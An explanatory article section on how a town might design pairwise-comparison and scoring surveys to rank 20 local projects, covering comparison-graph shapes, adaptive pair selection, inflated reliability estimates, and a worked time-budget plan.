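### Which pairs should people compare?

In a comparison graph, each project is a dot, and a line joins any two projects that people compare. The graph has to be connected, because no number of comparisons within two separate groups of projects can place both groups on one scale.

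The same mathematics describes electrical circuits. If people state the size of each gap with noise σ, each answer acts like a one-unit resistor, and the variance of an estimated gap is σ² times the resistance between the two projects. Extra routes between them lower the resistance and therefore the variance. For plain comparisons of nearly tied options, the variance is π/2 times as high.

Suppose the town has 20 projects and can collect 190 answers. It could arrange the projects in a chain and ask about each neighbouring pair ten times. Each link then has a resistance of 0.1, and the two ends are 19 links apart, so the resistance between them is 1.9. If the town asks about every pair once instead, the resistance between any two projects is 0.1. The chain's estimate of the gap between its two end projects therefore has 19 times the variance of the estimate from asking about every pair.

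Shah and colleagues worked out how the total squared error grows with the number of options d and the number of answers n. The last column below applies the resistance calculation to 20 projects:

| Graph | Different pairs | Growth of total squared error | Answers needed for equal average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every pair | 190 | d²/n | 1 |
| Expander: each project against a few others | 40 | d²/n | 1.3 times as many |
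| Star: one project against all the others | 19 | d²/n | 1.9 times |
| Barbell: two complete groups of ten, joined by one pair | 91 | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 3.9 times |
| Path: a chain of neighbours | 19 | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 7 times |

An expander is a graph with few lines but many short routes. The town could arrange 20 projects in a ring in random order, then compare each one with the next and with the one six places further on. That takes 40 comparisons per round and gives every project four opponents. With hundreds of projects, randomly chosen opponents would work better than fixed jumps.

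A star is nearly as easy to organise, but its usefulness depends on the project in the middle. If everyone prefers that project, say the leaking library roof, to all the others, the answers give no information about how the others rank. A town with two districts is likely to make the mistake of using a barbell, in which residents compare their own district's projects and only one question links the two lists.

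Shah and colleagues tested five graphs, including all of these except the star, by having crowd workers judge circles, ages and distances. The results generally matched the theory: the complete graph did best and the path did worst. They recommend an expander with few lines when answers are scarce, because comparing every pair even once takes 190 comparisons here.

### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

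A system can also use earlier answers to choose the next pair. Close matches are the most informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with odds of 2 to 1 gives 89% as much information as an even match, and one with odds of 19 to 1 gives only 19%.

Schools and exam boards have used this idea to assess work that is hard to mark. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges ranked 357 design portfolios with 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The first pairs were random. For the next few rounds, the software matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament, then chose pairs with estimated odds of about 2 to 1 that one would beat the other.

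How much adaptive selection saves depends on the baseline. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) replayed existing judgements of images and videos using different selection methods. Adaptive methods typically reached a correlation above 0.9 with the full results after 10% of the comparisons. But in the full results 15 people judged every pair, so 10% was still 1.5 answers per pair, which would be 285 comparisons for 20 projects. The simple Swiss method ranked items about as well as random selection, or slightly better, when there were few answers.

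The best selection rule also depends on the noise. In simulations by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*), choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule that tries to spread the estimates apart relative to their uncertainty gave better rankings. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values assumes that the system sometimes picks a pair at random.

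### Why adaptive results can look too reliable

The usual reliability figure for such rankings compares the spread of the estimates with their uncertainty:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated values, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the SD was almost 3 and the typical standard error about 0.67, which gave a reliability of 0.95.

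Adaptive selection can inflate the SD. Suppose 16 projects are equally good and residents choose by tossing a coin. After four Swiss rounds, one project has won four times. Its last opponent had won three times before they met, which raises that opponent's estimated score and so pushes the winner's estimate even higher. With random pairing, the winner's opponents would have had average records. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed in simulations that adaptive selection can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random answers.

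Having a second team rank the same work can expose the problem. When two teams judged the same International Baccalaureate essays, the software calculated a reliability of 0.95, but Kimbell reports that the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The figures were closer in two studies of mathematics work, where the reported reliability was around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

The software's developers responded by requiring a larger estimated gap between the two pieces of work. With a gap of 1.5 units on the Bradley-Terry scale, the better piece should win 82% of the time. They also recommend at least 15 rounds before anyone trusts the reliability figure. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that another company, No More Marking, stopped investigating adaptive selection because of such concerns.

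Choosing pairs 1.5 units apart loses much of the benefit of adaptive selection, because each comparison carries only 60% of the information of an even match. Random pairs carry about 50% on average if the true values have a standard deviation of 1.9 units, which the researcher Tom Bramley told Kimbell is realistic. Adaptive selection helps much more when the values are widely spread, because most random pairs are then too easy to provide much information.

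For a small survey, a fixed expander may therefore be the better choice. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison counts for both of its items, so 20 projects need about 100 comparisons. They recommend aiming for a reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

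A town that chooses pairs adaptively can check the result by running the procedure separately with two groups and correlating the rankings. Splitting one group's answers in half is a weaker check, because the same early answers helped select the pairs in both halves. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a new reliability measure that rose with accuracy in their simulations. But one of their selection rules picks pairs to raise that measure, so an independent check would still be useful.

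### Many comparisons and a few scores

Adding a few scores to many comparisons shows roughly how far apart the projects are, and can link groups of projects that nobody has compared with each other. In the crowd experiments, the comparisons of ages didn't link all the photographs, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues couldn't estimate the ages from the comparisons alone. Adding the comparisons to the scores raised the rank correlation with the true ages from 0.81 to 0.88.

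They also simulated an experiment on 30 images with c = 1.24. In about 4,600 seconds of total effort, comparisons gave a typical error of 0.20 units and scores gave 0.28. A mixture gave 0.21, even though a fifth of the scores were missing and the comparison graph was in two pieces. Mixing is therefore a reasonable choice when the noise is unknown, although it usually does slightly worse than the better format alone.

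*Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses a few scores as anchors for a long ranking. Suppose comparisons rank the mural lowest, then the playground, the bicycle racks and the roof. Residents score the mural at 45, the playground at 39 and the roof at 80. The first two scores contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 42. The racks have no score, so they take the value of the nearest scored project below them, also 42. More anchors make these estimates finer.

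Their method is meant to predict the values of new items from each item's features. In a simulation with a perfect ranking of 1,000 items, about 50 noisy scores predicted nearly as well as 1,000 exact ones.

In a further experiment, crowd workers judged the prices of Airbnb listings, which are more like a town's projects than circles or photographs are, because people have to read about them. A comparison took 64 seconds on average and a score took 63. Comparisons put 31% of pairs in the wrong order, against 41% for pairs of scores. Most pairs of scores probably came from two different workers, so differences between lenient and strict workers may explain part of the gap. For the same total working time, comparisons and scores together predicted prices better than scores alone, even though comparisons were no quicker.

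### Twenty projects, ten people, 30 minutes each

Suppose the town wants amounts for 20 projects, and ten residents have half an hour each. Reading the descriptions takes 15 seconds per project, or five minutes in all, which leaves each resident 1,500 seconds for answers.

Assume that a comparison takes 10 seconds and a score takes 12, and that their noise is 12 and 10 points, as in the pilot. Each resident could then make 150 comparisons or give 125 scores. The table shows the standard error of the average gap between two nearly tied projects, first under these assumptions and then with one of them changed:

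| Assumptions | Comparisons only | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.7 points | 1.8 points |
| People reread the descriptions, so a comparison takes 20 seconds | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| The noise of a score is 15 points | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| The noise of a comparison is 16 points | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The choice also depends on how different the projects are. If their utilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, many random pairs have an obvious winner, and the average error for comparisons in the first row rises to about 3 points. The error for scores stays at 1.8.

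But the last column is too optimistic, because collecting 125 scores means scoring every project about six times in one sitting. If residents remember their first scores and repeat them, the later rounds add no information and the error is 4.5 points, or 6.7 with the noisier scores. Comparisons suffer less from this problem because there are 190 different pairs to ask about.

A mixed plan suits these conditions:

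| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 5 | Read all the descriptions |
| 4 | Score every project once, in random order |
| 21 | Make 126 comparisons: 40 from the ring, 70 between projects with similar results so far, and 16 repeats to measure noise |

The standard error for near ties is again about 1.7 points, so the round of scores barely reduces accuracy. It also lets the town express the gaps in points instead of units of noise. Each resident makes enough comparisons for the town to estimate that person's utilities separately and then average across residents, which avoids mistaking differences in taste for noise. One resident's estimated gap would be off by about 5 points.

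If the town needed only a ranking, it could probably stop much sooner. Kimbell describes an early trial in which six researchers each made 40 comparisons between 20 portfolios. The resulting order correlated at 0.89 with the one already established. At ten seconds each, those 240 comparisons would take the town's ten residents four minutes per person. The portfolios may have differed more clearly than the projects do, so the town should check whether the leading projects are still close before it stops.

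Asking each person more questions doesn't reduce the error from asking too few people. If the ten residents represent a whole town, and the gap between two projects varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points, sampling alone adds an error of 6.3 points (20/√10), and noise in the answers brings the total to 6.5. The same 300 minutes would give 30 residents ten minutes each, enough to read the descriptions and score every project once. The noise in their answers would be higher, at 2.6 points, but the total error would fall to 4.5. The half-hour plan makes more sense for a committee of ten when only its members' preferences count.
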